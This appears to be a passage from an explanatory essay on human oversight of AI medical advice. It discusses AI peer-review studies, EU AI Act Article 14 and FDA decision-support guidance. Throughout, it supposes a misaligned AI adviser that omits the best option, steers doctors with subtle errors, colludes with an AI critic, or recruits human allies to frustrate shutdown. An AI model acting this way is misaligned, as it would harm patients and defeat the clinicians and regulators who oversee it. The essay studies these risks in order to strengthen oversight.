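Several AI critics together can catch many more errors than one. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst 30, but together they caught 93. All seven errors that no system caught were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A misaligned adviser could exploit this weakness by leaving the best drug off a list of options while keeping everything on the list true. Litvak did not count false alarms, so it is unclear how many a person would have to read through to find the 93 real errors.

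Adding more AI reviewers may bring less variety than adding people. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers and 5.1% for an AI and a human. Of the points that AI reviewers raised and no human did, 81.8% were correct, so an AI was a useful addition to a human panel.

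All these studies tested critics on unintentional errors or on errors that people had planted. A critic trained in the same way as the adviser might share its aims as well as its blind spots. Jain and colleagues argue for keeping people involved partly because a sufficiently capable AI rater could sabotage the rating process. An AI critic protects against a misaligned adviser only if the critic is itself trustworthy, which is as hard to establish as the adviser's trustworthiness.

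### What the rules require

European and American rules both treat human review as a safeguard, and both recognise automation bias. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, stop it, and remain aware of automation bias.

Most medical devices that contain AI count as high-risk under the EU AI Act (DLA Piper, *Digital Omnibus and AI Act updates*), but in June 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). Medical devices belong to the second group. The industry had asked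 for them to follow device law alone, but EU lawmakers rejected this in the final agreement (Taylor Wessing, *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*). The European Commission may still limit how the AI Act applies where device law contains similar requirements (SCL, *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*).

In the United States, a human check can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates decision-support software as a medical device. Under a 2016 law, the software is not a device if it meets four criteria. It must not analyse medical images or signals such as ECGs, it must work from medical information, and it must support a health professional's decision instead of replacing it. It must also be intended to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on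 them.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. It recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unexpected patient data. Software for urgent decisions does not meet the criteria because the professional is unlikely to have time for a review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) criticises the FDA for not defining "urgent" precisely.

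The FDA has good reason to exclude urgent decisions, although the evidence that time pressure makes people accept more errors is mixed. Its confidence in review when there is enough time is harder to justify. Software that lists possible diagnoses from symptoms and laboratory results can meet the criteria, and the doctor's review then takes the place of the regulator's. ChatGPT did a similar task in Qazi's trial, where physicians' review did not stop flawed advice from lowering their scores.

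Information about how a system works also helps more against accidental errors than against errors that serve a hidden aim. A doctor who reads that a model did poorly on patients with kidney disease can take extra care with those patients, but no such description will warn of an aim that the developer doesn't know about. If the basis given for a recommendation is an explanation the model wrote, the doctor is checking the advice against material from the same source. In Khanna's experiment, such explanations made wrong advice more persuasive.

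Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance sets a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. The FDA says only that some developers may need to test whether users can review the recommendations. A developer could therefore follow either closely without knowing whether doctors catch 60% of the system's errors or 10%.

### What a human check still provides

Even a weak check is worth having. In the example above, doctors who catch only 10% of the errors still protect five patients. Doctors also catch gross errors well, as Festor's simulation showed. If they reliably stop a tenfold overdose, a misaligned model can cause harm only through errors small enough for them to miss, which are often less dangerous. But a recommendation to wait two weeks before ordering a scan may look reasonable, and the patient may die because of the delay.

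Human oversight also makes a particular person responsible for each decision. A harmed patient has someone to question, and the doctor has a reason to be careful, though malpractice law can also discourage doctors from overriding an AI. Jain and colleagues add that people have a right to make some judgements themselves. Whether a patient would accept a greater risk of dying for a better chance of walking again depends on what that patient values, and even an AI that could predict the answer accurately would still have to ask the patient.

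People can also shut a system down without catching every error, and one suspicious doctor may be enough to prompt this. In Barrit's experiment, two of 225 physicians (just under 1%) suspected they were being steered. If every doctor in a hospital independently had that same chance of becoming suspicious, there would be a 59% chance that at least one of 100 doctors would. Many more physicians in the experiment noticed something unusual, including about a quarter of those who made harmful decisions. A hospital that collected and compared reports of anything unusual might discover a pattern that no single doctor could see.

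That estimate is optimistic. A model that interfered less often would arouse less suspicion. Doctors also report problems with systems that are working properly, so someone would have to pick out the one genuine report from the false alarms. Many doctors may report nothing, as most participants in Schlicker's study did not mention the AI's decline unless asked.

Shutting the system down also has to remain practical. Gibbs reports Christiano's concern that a very capable AI could recruit human allies and create confusion about who was causing a problem. A more ordinary obstacle is that a hospital's doctors may have come to depend on the AI to read scans or find polyps. Switching it off would then cause some harm, and managers may hesitate to do so because of one doctor's suspicion.
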